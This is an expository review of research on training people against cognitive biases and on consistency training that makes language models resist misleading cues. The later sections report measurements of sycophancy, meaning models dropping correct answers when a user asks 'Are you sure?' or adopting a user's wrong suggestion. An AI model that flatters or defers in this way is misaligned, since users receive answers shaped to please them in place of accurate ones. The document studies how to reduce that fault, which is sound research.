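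The answer is A and 7, because the A could have the wrong number behind it and the 7 could have an A behind it, which would break the rule. Nothing behind the B or the 4 could break it. Most people get this wrong, often by choosing the 4 and leaving out the 7. But Fong and colleagues recount that people had no trouble when the cards were envelopes and the rule was that a sealed letter needs a 50-lire stamp.

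Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues (1986), in *Pragmatic versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning*, tried to teach people to solve such problems. Explaining "if... then" abstractly helped little without worked examples, and even a course in logic hardly helped. Teaching a rule about obligations worked better: "If precondition P is satisfied, action A must be taken." Aczel and colleagues point out that this helped only on versions of the task where people could treat the task's rule as an obligation.

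Holyoak and Cheng (1995) explain these results by proposing that people mostly reason with schemas that lie between concrete cases and formal logic. Each schema covers a broad area, such as social regulations or cause and effect, and people use it to decide what to check. On this account, the obligation rule was easy to teach because people already had something like it, as they did with the law of large numbers, but they had much less to build on when learning the logician's "if... then".

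Other studies suggest that formal logic can be taught, though with difficulty. Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, found significant transfer from undergraduate logic courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems. One version of the course used a graphical computer program and another used traditional symbols, and the version that suited a student depended on their aptitudes. Lehman and colleagues found that graduate training in psychology, medicine and law improved reasoning about conditionals, while training in chemistry did not. This fits Holyoak and Cheng's account, because students in the first three fields spend years studying uncertain causes or rules that people may have broken. But graduate programs differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide.

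Knowing examples can also help people reason logically by supplying counterexamples. Someone judging whether "x² = 9" implies "x = 3" only has to think of −3 to see that it doesn't. In the last of four studies in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025), training designed to give adults more examples improved their conditional reasoning about algebra. Some apparent failures of logic may therefore be gaps in knowledge, which a more general rule wouldn't fill.

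The human results suggest that a principle for a language model would work better if its wording were close to a schema, such as "When a user disputes an answer, check whether they have given a new argument or source", than if it were as abstract as formal logic, such as "Draw only valid conclusions". However, a model trained on large amounts of logic and mathematics may need schema-like wording less than an undergraduate does.

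### Failing to notice that a rule applies

People can also know a solution, be able to use it, and still not think of it. Gick and Holyoak (1980) showed this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays would do nothing. The best solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

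Before seeing the puzzle, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are planted with mines that a large force would set off, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. In one experiment with 143 students, the researchers told those who had read a story that it might contain a hint. At least part of the converging-rays solution was proposed by 76% of the students who had read about the attack, compared with 8% of those who had read no story.

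The similarity of the two problems also mattered. Other students read about a general who divides his troops among the same roads to put on an impressive parade, and 49% of them found the solution. Separate raters had judged that the parade story and the attack story suggested the solution about equally. The parade story was harder to use because its general divides his troops for a different reason than the attacking general does.

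In Pedone and colleagues' (2001) summary of these experiments, typically about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% solve it after reading the fortress story, and roughly another 50% solve it once someone tells them to use the story. About half the participants therefore had the solution in memory and could apply it, but didn't connect it with the problem in front of them. The hint was only that the story was relevant, with no explanation of how the army resembled the rays.

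Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* replicated the benefit of a hint and compared missing the analogy to forgetting an intention. Someone who means to buy milk on the way home may drive past the shop, even though they would remember at once if asked. In both cases, the difficulty is recalling something at the right moment.

People also seem to have trouble recognizing when the law of large numbers applies. In Fong and colleagues' first experiment, people used statistical ideas in 75% of answers to problems about obvious chance, 48% for measurable things and 33% for personal impressions. When they did use one, they used it well 63%, 53% and 55% of the time, and these differences were not statistically significant. The type of problem mostly affected whether they thought of the rule.

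Another of their experiments changed only the cue that chance was involved. In one version of a problem, a businesswoman returns to restaurants where she had an excellent first meal and is usually disappointed. Only 5% of students with no statistics training gave a statistical explanation, such as that she had been lucky the first time. In another version, a traveler who can't read the menu picks his meals by dropping a pencil on it, and 50% of a comparable group gave a statistical explanation. Cues can remind people of a rule without giving them the understanding to use it well. Only about 10% of the untrained students' statistical answers were good, compared with almost 80% for scientists with extensive training.

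This distinction affects how to interpret a failed transfer test. A person who ignores sample size when choosing a college may not know the rule, or may know it but not see that a college visit is a sample. Explaining the rule further would help in the first case but might well do nothing in the second.

### Teaching several rules at once

If noticing is the difficulty, training could target it directly, for example by having people compare two stories that differ on the surface and work out what they have in common. Aczel and colleagues cite a study in which management students who learned bargaining principles this way were nearly three times as likely to use them in a negotiation as students who only read the same cases.

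Aczel and colleagues applied the method to ten biases, including anchoring, overconfidence, neglect of sample size and the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it). They divided 154 Hungarian university students into two training groups of 50 and an untrained group of 54. Each training group attended a three-hour session. For some biases, the students received a presentation with real-life examples, an explanation and techniques for avoiding the bias. For the others, they first had to find the common structure in several stories, then received the explanation, recalled or imagined committing the bias themselves, and planned how to avoid it. Each bias was taught to one group by the first method and to the other group by the second, so the researchers could compare the methods.

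Four weeks later, students had reliably improved only on a group of four statistical questions. These covered sample size, base rates (how common something is to begin with), regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones) and judging whether two things vary together. Students trained with analogies gained about 0.6 points more on this group than untrained students. The presentation group gained about 0.3 points more than untrained students, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two training methods. When the researchers analyzed the four questions separately, they found reliable improvement only on sample size. They found no significant improvement on framing effects, anchoring, sunk costs, outcome bias or overconfidence.

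The study could easily have missed modest effects, because it measured each bias with a single question. It also spent about two hours on the analogies and about one on the presentation, so any advantage of the analogies may come partly from extra practice. Still, three hours of training had little detectable effect on most of these biases after a month. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a general course on biases will improve judgment broadly, though trials that train people against one specific bias may give different results.

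Aczel and colleagues suggest that people make the statistical errors because they lack knowledge, which teaching can supply, whereas the other biases may occur when people know better but fail to override their first response. If so, the successes with people are a poor guide to how training on principles would affect a language model, because a capable model has read about sample size many times and its faults are more likely to be failures to use what it knows.

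Forecasting tournaments offer a more encouraging result. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which volunteers gave probabilities for real political and economic events. Some volunteers took a training module lasting less than an hour. It taught general guidelines, such as starting from how often similar events have happened and adjusting as new evidence arrives, along with some advice specific to politics.

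The tournaments graded forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (The tournaments summed the squared gaps over all possible outcomes, which doubles these figures for a yes-or-no question but doesn't affect percentage changes.) Trained forecasters scored 6 to 11% better than untrained forecasters in each of the four years. On the scale used in these examples, an improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188.

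This is a modest gain, but it came from a very short course and appeared on varied questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. The forecasters also had to decide which guideline fit each question. Because the module taught all the guidelines together, the comparison can't show which ones helped, or whether the general ones helped more than the political advice. Such a score can also serve as a reward in training language models.

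### Whether language models share the weak point

These experiments best support teaching a rule together with examples. Fong and colleagues found that the combination worked better than either part alone, and Cheng and colleagues found that teaching abstract logic had little effect without examples. It is less clear that models share the main human difficulty, which is recognizing when a rule applies.

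It may be milder for two reasons. Fong and colleagues' participants had 25 minutes and at most three worked problems, whereas a developer can train a model on thousands of varied cases, which gives it far more practice at recognizing when a principle applies. A developer can also put the principle in the instructions the model receives before every conversation, giving it a constant reminder that people rarely have.

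On the other hand, a model that learned a principle from training documents is in much the same position as someone who read the fortress story earlier, because there is no hint in a user's message that the principle is relevant. A permanent reminder to demand evidence could also lead the model to challenge users who have already provided enough, much as some trained participants complained about samples that were large enough.

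A developer could adapt Gick and Holyoak's method by giving a trained model the same held-out problems with and without a sentence saying that the principle may be relevant. If the reminder raises the model's score sharply, the model has learned the principle but often fails to notice when to use it, and more varied practice should help more than further explanation. If the reminder changes little and the score is still low, the model probably can't apply the principle. The developer should also give the untrained model the same reminder, because if it improves just as much, the training added nothing beyond what the reminder provides.

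## Human trials of training against named biases

In these trials, researchers name a few biases in advance, train people against them and then measure the same biases. This is the closest human counterpart to patching, although people in the trials also learn what the bias is and how to avoid it, while a patch for a language model may consist only of examples with the right answers. Aczel and colleagues taught ten biases in three hours and found little change a month later. Other researchers spent about an hour on three biases and got better results.

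### A detective game and a video

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, ran two experiments with funding from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The agency had picked out six biases that it thought affected every kind of intelligence analysis. The first experiment targeted three of them:

- the bias blind spot
- confirmation bias, which is gathering and interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already believes
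- the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behavior by their character and overlooking their situation

The second experiment targeted anchoring, social projection (assuming others think and feel as we do) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case).

Participants first took a test of the three biases in a laboratory in Pittsburgh. The researchers randomly assigned each person to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour, and tested everyone again immediately afterward. Participants took a final test online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. In each experiment, about 240 people finished the laboratory session, and about four in five of them took the final test.

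The video defined each bias, showed actors committing it and suggested remedies, such as looking for other explanations. The game let players commit the biases themselves. In the first experiment's game, players searched for a missing neighbor and had to judge people and test hunches on limited evidence. After each of the three levels, they got an explanation of the biases, a report on how biased their own decisions were, and practice problems with immediate feedback.

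| Training | Fall in bias right after training | Fall in bias at the last test |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46.25% | 34.76% (8 weeks) |
| Video, first experiment | 18.60% | 20.10% (8 weeks) |
| Game, second experiment | 31.94% | 23.57% (12 weeks) |
| Video, second experiment | 25.70% | 19.20% (12 weeks) |

About three-quarters of the games' initial effect remained two or three months later, a good result for an hour of training.

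The effects differed widely between biases, which the averages don't show. Researchers often express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At the last test, the games' effect was 1.05 for representativeness but only 0.58 for confirmation bias and 0.54 for projection. By then, the video did as well as the game for representativeness, but it did much less for confirmation bias (0.26) and almost nothing for projection (0.14). The result for representativeness fits Aczel and colleagues' suggestion that people make statistical errors because they lack knowledge, which an explanation is enough to supply.

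Morewedge and colleagues accept that they can't yet say exactly why the games worked better than the videos. They lean towards crediting practice and feedback, but the games also lasted twice as long and taught some general rules that the videos didn't, for example that a large sample is more accurate than a small one.

The experiments also tested whether people could recognize the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, the average score on this test rose from 35 to 69 after the video and from 36 to 59 after the game. Immediately after training, the people who had watched the video knew more about the biases, but those who had played the game committed them less. The second experiment had the same result. A developer who trains a model on documents about biases should not take the model's ability to explain them as a sign that it will avoid them.

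### New formats for a trained bias

Morewedge and colleagues describe the improvement as "domain-general". Their evidence comes from the first experiment, whose test contained six kinds of problem about confirmation bias, only three of which the game had taught. In one of the taught kinds, a cook replaces the usual ingredients in a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour, the cake turns out well, and the player has to find out whether the honey was responsible. The right test is to bake another cake with sugar instead of honey, keeping the margarine and brown flour.

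Right after the game, players had improved about as much on the kinds of problems they hadn't been taught (d = 0.79) as on the kinds they had (d = 0.78). Eight weeks later, the effects were 0.65 for untaught kinds and 0.24 for taught ones, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for starting scores.

This is transfer from training on a bias to new formats of the same bias. Neither experiment tested transfer to a bias it hadn't taught, because each measured only the three biases it taught. The researchers could have tested this by giving players of the first game the anchoring questions from the second experiment.

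Even the transfer to new formats is less certain than it looks. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking similar tests three times. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021), a review of such studies, describes an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which some people watched a video unrelated to biases. Eight weeks later they were less biased than just after watching it, though the experiment's games had a larger effect. Repeated testing can't explain why Morewedge and colleagues' games worked better than their videos, since both groups took the same tests. But only people who played the game were compared on taught and untaught formats, and repeated testing could account for part of their improvement on both formats.

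It is also somewhat unclear which formats were new. Morewedge and colleagues cite a 1968 paper by Peter Wason for one of the untaught problem types, but a later paper from the same group cites it for the four-card selection task and lists that task among those the game teaches. This may only be a citation error.

### An unannounced test

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports a much tougher test. HEC Paris, a business school, offered its graduate students the first of the two games as free training in managerial decisions. The students also received a business case about a car-racing team in one of their regular classes, from a different instructor. Nobody told them it was connected to the game.

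Each student had to decide whether a racing team should race or withdraw, in a case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The team's engines have sometimes failed, but the payoffs favor racing if another failure is unlikely. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and it looks inconclusive by itself. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without failures. Students who compare the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature, but students who look only for support for racing can easily stop at the first graph.

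Excluding students who might have already known the case left 290 decisions. Of the 182 students who had played the game beforehand, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't.

Trained students were 19% less likely than untrained students to choose the worse option, which was to race. The share who raced was 13.4 percentage points lower with training, an 18.6% reduction from the untrained share of 72.2%. The abstract now on the journal's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives the 19% figure, but the accepted manuscript, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, and the article as first printed both give 29%. The 29% figure doesn't match the reduction in the odds of racing either, which was 45%.

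Students weren't randomly assigned to groups. They picked their own sessions from a 20-day schedule, and those whose session came before the case counted as trained. Better decision-makers might have signed up for earlier sessions. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades, work experience and other differences, and the effect remained. They also compared only the 94 students whose sessions fell within three days before or after the case, and who had therefore chosen similar dates. In this group, 48.0% of the trained students raced, compared with 72.7% of the untrained students. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have been better.

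The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Most trained students had played the game no more than 11 days before the case, and 56.8% of them raced. Another 57 had played it six to seven weeks before, and 63.2% of them raced. The difference between these groups is not statistically significant, which the researchers take as a sign that the effect did not fade. But the later group's rate was only nine points below the untrained students' 72.2%, and with so few people a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

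The students' written reasons give some idea of what the training changed. The game taught players to look for evidence against a hypothesis, but trained students gave only slightly more arguments against racing than untrained students did (1.23 on average compared with 1.08), and the difference was not significant. They gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 compared with 2.07), so the game seems to have made them less inclined to accumulate arguments for an appealing option. Sellier and colleagues concede, however, that students may have written these reasons to justify a choice they had already made.

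Withdrawing was the only good answer, so students would also have looked less biased if the game had only made them more timid. Trained students were less confident in their decisions. The researchers found that confidence did not explain the effect, but a second version of the case, in which the data favored racing, would have been a more convincing check. The equivalent check for a model trained against sycophancy would be to give it a correct, well-supported hint and see whether it now ignores users altogether.

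Korteling and colleagues raise a different doubt. They suspect that the students learned a narrow trick, testing a hypothesis by trying to disprove it, but kept their broader tendency to favor existing beliefs. The study can't rule this out. Still, the students learned the trick on card puzzles, cakes and questions about extraverts, then applied it to a problem about racing engines an average of 18 days later with no reminder. If it is a trick, it is fairly general, and an AI developer would be pleased if a case-by-case correction carried over that far.

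In the same study, trained students also scored higher on the cognitive reflection test, three questions that each have an appealing wrong answer (2.44 correct on average, compared with 2.18). The game doesn't teach these questions, so it may have made people more reflective in general. But the trained students could just as well have been more reflective to begin with, and there was no test before training to rule this out.

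### Training national risk analysts

Students are easy to recruit, but biases matter more in people whose judgments guide policy. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 71 analysts recruited through the closing conference of one European country's national risk assessment, an official estimate of dangers such as floods and terrorism. They made up more than half of the country's national risk analysts. The researchers compared them with 118 master's students in related programs.

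The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a short lecture on cognitive biases and then worked together through the racing case, which Sellier and colleagues had used as a test rather than as training. Before and immediately after the training, participants answered questions designed to reveal confirmation bias, some about national risks and some about unrelated subjects. Fifty-six analysts and 116 students completed the questions both times.

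Both groups showed less confirmation bias after the session. They improved by similar amounts, and it made no difference whether the questions concerned national risks. Both groups still showed considerable bias. On a scale from 0 (no biased answers) to 1 (only biased answers), the analysts' average never fell below 0.35 and the students' never fell below 0.45.

The analysts were less biased than the students on both kinds of question. The researchers had expected them to do better only on questions about risk, because earlier research had found that expertise helps little outside the expert's own field. Years of weighing evidence about floods and pandemics may have taught the analysts a habit they use elsewhere, or people with that habit may be more likely to become analysts.

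The session also slightly reduced the bias blind spot. If a single lesson, such as "question your own first impression", had produced both improvements, people who improved most on one bias should have tended to improve most on the other. The correlation between the two improvements was close to zero in both groups. This is only weak evidence against a shared cause, because the difference between two short tests is a noisy measure of improvement.

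This experiment provides weaker evidence than the field study that the training worked. It had no untrained group and no delayed test, so repeated testing could explain some of the improvement, and nobody knows whether the improvement lasted the week. The questions were also adapted from those of Morewedge and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with this one. Two of the three, Carey Morewedge and Irene Scopelliti, also worked on the field study. Three successes by overlapping teams that reused some of each other's materials are weaker evidence than three by independent teams.

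### What the reviews found

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that had tested debiasing either at least two weeks after training or in a realistic setting unlike the training. Of the 52 articles they found, 29 were off topic or weren't experiments on reducing cognitive bias, 6 tested only near transfer, and 5 tested neither lasting effects nor transfer. They kept the remaining 12, all of which tested whether effects lasted. Only one of these, the study by Sellier and colleagues, tested transfer to a different context in a way the reviewers accepted.

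All of the 12 studies except Aczel and colleagues' used games or videos, mostly to target the same six biases that Morewedge and colleagues had studied. Games generally did better than videos, but in one of Rhodes and colleagues' experiments, no game outperformed the video after 12 weeks. The reviewers draw no conclusion about anchoring because the questions meant to measure it were not consistent enough with one another. The reductions in anchoring that Morewedge and colleagues report therefore deserve little weight. This is unfortunate because anchoring is also a common target in work on language models.

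The reviewers conclude that there is not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions. They are slightly too harsh on the one study of transfer. They first report its result correctly as 19%, but later treat this relative reduction in bad decisions as the share of students who showed transfer, and call it low. If the two groups were comparable, the training changed the decisions of about 13 in every 100 students. That effect is modest, but it came from a single session of less than two hours.

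A newer review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), covers far more trials. It includes 54 randomized trials with students, with 10,941 participants and 383 measured effects. Its main estimate combines 160 of those effects, from 41 studies, which compared how often trained and untrained students committed a bias. The result was g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), where g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. This means the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

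The true effect may be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues found some risk of publication bias, which arises when trials with disappointing results go unpublished. They also rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias from flaws in how researchers ran or reported it. They left open whether what students learn carries over beyond the classroom.

Training reduced some biases much more than others. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post about the review by two of its authors, reports that good feedback reduced overconfidence, while confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge". Swaryandini told EducationHQ, an education news site, that people stay overconfident because nobody tells them when they are wrong, which is a plausible reason that feedback helps.

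The finding on confirmation bias seems to contradict the three studies by Morewedge, Scopelliti and their colleagues, in which training reduced that bias. The studies' designs may explain much of the difference. Two compared people's scores before and after training, with no untrained group, and the third did not assign students at random. The review also found representativeness hard to change, but representativeness showed the largest improvement in Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment. The label "representativeness" may be too broad. In a study by Lee and colleagues that Korteling and colleagues summarize, training reduced three forms of representativeness but not a fourth, the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one outcome the other is due.

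The blog post also reports that teaching people about several biases together worked better than teaching them about one at a time. This suggests that, in people, patches for different biases don't interfere with each other and may even reinforce one another. The remedies do overlap, since "consider other explanations" helps with several biases. But reviews usually make such comparisons between different trials, and a trial that covers several biases may also use a better method. Morewedge and colleagues' games, for instance, covered three biases each and included plenty of feedback, which the blog post describes as essential. Randomly assigning people to learn about one bias or several, with equal time on each, would settle the question.

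### A semester of practice

Most of these trials lasted an hour or two, but *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) compared semester-long critical thinking classes with other philosophy classes in a field experiment with 397 undergraduates. The critical thinking classes taught one rule for each bias. Students first used the rule in cases where it came naturally, until they were committed to it, and then spent the rest of the semester practicing it in cases where they were less likely to apply it correctly.

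The students in these classes ended up much less prone to four errors: the sunk cost fallacy, treating correlation as proof of causation, overlooking regression to the mean, and ignoring opportunity costs (what one gives up by choosing one option over another). The effects were larger than d = 0.80, about three times the average in Swaryandini and colleagues' review, and they lasted at least 16 months. If students chose their own classes, as undergraduates usually do, some of the difference may have existed before the classes began.

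This method addresses a weakness found by Gick and Holyoak: people often fail to notice when something they know applies. It is also the human training most like what a developer can do for a model, with one correction per fault and many varied cases for each. It seems to have worked very well for the faults it covered, except the gambler's fallacy. Students did not get better at avoiding that fallacy, even though they got better at recognizing regression to the mean. Bishop and colleagues had taught a rule for both, so the result is little evidence about faults that nobody taught, but it shows that students can improve on one error about chance without improving on a similar one.

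None of these human trials cleanly tests whether training against one bias reduces another. That test is much easier to run on language models. A developer can train a model against anchoring alone and then measure dozens of other faults, using an exact copy of the model without that training as the control. Repeated testing can't produce a false improvement, because taking a test doesn't change a model unless the developer trains it on the results.

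## Language models trained against one bias and tested on others

In 2024, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to resist one misleading influence, the user's suggested answer, and then measured how much eight others affected it. Later researchers have built several variants of their method.

### How the researchers measured bias

Consistency training teaches the model to answer a question that contains a cue the same way it did without the cue. Half of the 10,000 target responses contained written reasoning, and half gave only an answer. The researchers also added 10,000 ordinary requests, each paired with the model's own reply, so that it would stay good at following instructions.

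Fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to cues, so the researchers trained a control model on its own responses to questions without a cue. Any improvement in the control can't come from practice at resisting cues.

They measure the biased reasoning rate, which is how often the model picks a particular wrong option when a cue points to it, minus how often it picks that option when there is no cue. The subtraction removes mistakes the model would have made anyway. GPT-3.5 chose the wrong option 35.5% of the time when the user suggested it and 12.5% of the time when nobody did, so its rate was 23%. After training, it chose the suggested option 15.6% of the time, which gives a rate of about 3%. The ratio of the rate after training to the rate before is 0.14 in this case. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0 means the bias is gone.

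Two of the nine influences don't point to a particular wrong option. For "Are you sure?", the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. For answer order, the model picks the better of two texts, and the rate is how often its choice changes when the texts swap places.

### Results on eight other influences

| Misleading influence | Before | Control | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
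| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% | 0.14 |
| Same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% | 0.29 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% | 0.34 |
| Black square next to an option | 52% | 34% | 21% | 0.41 |
| Trivial fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Outcome of a bet, when judging if it was wise | 34% | 33% | 25% | 0.73 |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% | 0.74 |
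| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% | 0.89 |
| Order of the two texts | 51% | 48% | 49% | 0.95 |

The average rate for the eight held-out influences fell by 37%, from 43% to 27%. The control's average fell by 12%, to 38%, so about a third of the improvement came from fine-tuning the model on its own answers and the rest came from the cues. The 20% reduction from the version with a single wording was not much better than the control's.

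Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in which influences improved. They thought the planted answer and the wrongly answered example were probably the most similar to the trained cue, since both contain text that presents an option as correct. Yet one has a ratio of 0.74 and the other 0.29. The black square contains no such text, and its ratio of 0.41 falls between them. How similar two cues look would have been a poor predictor of transfer here.

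The researchers suggest explanations for the two weakest results. An argument for a wrong option may lead the model to copy flawed steps of reasoning, whereas the other cues mostly draw it toward an option. Answer order involves no added text, so there is nothing for the model to learn to ignore. The method also can't train against this bias directly, because the developer would need a version of the question in which the answers have no order.

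The researchers also tested whether the model had become more consistent in general. They reworded each question in ten ways without changing the right answer or adding a cue. Before training, GPT-3.5's answers varied across the wordings with an entropy of 1.01 bits, about as much uncertainty as a coin toss. After the model was trained to give the same answer with and without a suggestion, the entropy was 1.10 bits, the same as for the control, so the training did not improve consistency across wordings.

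After the training, accuracy on ordinary questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5% (61.1% for the control). It fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a mistake the user has made. This suggests that the model had started to give less weight to what users write, even when the task depended on it.

The researchers read 971 of the models' explanations and counted those that argued coherently for the wrong answer the cue favored. The share of such explanations from GPT-3.5 fell from 27.2% before training to 15.1% afterward. A human grader would struggle to catch them on a difficult subject, but consistency training doesn't require anyone to spot them. Training only on bare answers also reduced bias from the held-out influences by 30% when the model later reasoned in writing.

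### Newer models and other versions of the method

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may have less of this fault. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* applied the same method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model already avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86.0% of the time, and training raised this to 89.2%. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller Google model, improved from 62.1% to 74.0%. These tests used only the kind of cue in the training data, so they don't show whether the benefit transferred to other biases.

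The same researchers found that training Gemini to imitate GPT-3.5's answers lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it to imitate its own answers instead, it scored 89.1%.

They also introduced activation consistency training, which works on the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. For the part of the prompt after the cue, training pushes these activations toward the values they have when the cue is absent. This barely changed sycophancy on Gemini (86.7%), though on smaller models it did about as well as training on responses. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies a similar method to attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier piece of text.

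The researchers who tested Gemini warn that models trained this way might learn to ignore too much. A test with only wrong suggestions can't detect this, and Chua and colleagues also used only wrong suggestions in their tests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) presents another variant, which also used only wrong suggestions in training.

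### Four methods on the same data

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct suggestions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with each of four methods. Three of the methods match the model's responses, activations or attention to what they would be without the cue. The fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it.

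All four methods used the same 1,213 questions with a user's suggestion placed before each one. About a fifth of the suggestions were correct. The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and these matched 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored.

They measured the fault differently from Chua and colleagues. They counted how often a cue toward a wrong option made a model choose that option, using only questions the model answered correctly without a cue. The five other cues in the table are the planted answer, the trivial fact, the wrongly answered example, the wrong argument and the black squares.

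| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, five other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, five other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| Matching responses | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| Matching activations | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| Matching attention | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Matching answer rates | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method worked on the trained cue, but transfer to the other cues was weaker. Matching answer rates transferred best, though on Gemma much of its lead came from an unintended preference for answer D. The trained model chose D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favors D will seem to resist any cue toward A, B or C. After the researchers adjusted for this, matching answer rates did about as well on the other cues as matching responses. On Llama, it kept a clear lead.

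Averages over the five cues also hide some interference. Response matching made both models more likely to accept an argument for a wrong option, raising the rate from 73.7% to 82.3% on Gemma and from 50.9% to 74.3% on Llama. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, such an argument was the only influence that became stronger in the control model, so fine-tuning a model on its own answers may partly explain the increase.

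Gupta and colleagues' control, which was also trained on its own answers without cues, supports the same conclusion for Llama. Its rate on the five other cues rose from 42.1% to 54.5%. On Gemma, however, the control achieved two-thirds of the improvement on the trained cue. Without the control, a developer could easily attribute all of that improvement to the cues.

How a method is implemented can matter as much as which method is chosen. One version of response matching on Gemma left out the instruction data, trained on the response but not the question text, and used a learning rate ten times higher. It cut the rate on the five other cues to 19.3%, lower than with any of the four standard methods. Published transfer figures are therefore not necessarily the limit of what this training can do.

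### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

Gupta and colleagues tested whether training reduced the influence of wrong suggestions more than that of correct ones. They used questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training, and added a suggestion naming either the correct option or a different wrong one. Before training, Llama followed the correct suggestions 66% of the time and the wrong ones 57% of the time. Training it to match activations reduced these rates to 18% and 15%, and training it to match answer rates reduced both to 5%. Across the four methods and both models, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

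This follows from the training objective. The target is always the answer the model gave without the cue, so a model that ignores the cue entirely gets a perfect score, and one that changes its answer for a good reason scores worse. Of the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, Gemma's answer without the cue differed from the suggestion on 144 and Llama's on 114. On those questions, the objective trained the model to give a wrong answer even though the prompt suggested the right one.

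Consistency training favors ignoring users' suggestions, even when those suggestions carry information. Ignoring them does no harm when users are only guessing. The method can also preserve a model's existing faults. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

However, the loss of correct suggestions is less damning than it sounds, because the prompt gave no reason to trust the user's suggestions. Only about a fifth of those in training were right, which is no better than guessing on a four-option question, so ignoring them was close to the best policy. The experiment shows that the training doesn't preserve a useful response to correct hints, but not whether the models would also ignore a suggestion backed by a textbook, which would be a more serious loss.

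### Targets that depend on whether the cue is right

If the target causes the problem, a better target might solve it. Gupta and colleagues tried two for response matching:

- One target treated each suggestion as coming from a user who is right with a fixed probability, such as 80%. The researchers shifted the model's original answer probabilities toward the suggested option using Bayes' rule, then drew the target answer from the result.
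- The other used the answer key. It kept the model's own answer if that was correct, replaced a wrong answer if the suggestion was correct, and dropped the remaining questions.

A method counted as selective if wrong suggestions lost at least 5 percentage points of influence and correct ones lost at most half as much as the wrong ones. None of the three methods met this standard on Gemma. Correct suggestions lost 1.26 times as much influence as wrong ones with standard response matching, 1.45 times as much with the Bayesian target at 80%, and 1.06 times as much with the answer key. Both new targets preserved more of the response to correct suggestions than standard matching did, but removed less of the response to wrong ones. On Llama, neither new target clearly reduced the influence of wrong suggestions.

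The prompts may explain this failure. Every cue was a bare suggestion, with nothing to indicate whether it was right. The target depended on the answer key, but the model had no access to the key, so it could be selective only by using its own partial knowledge of the answer, which small models often lack. A stronger test would mark some users as reliable and make their suggestions right more often.

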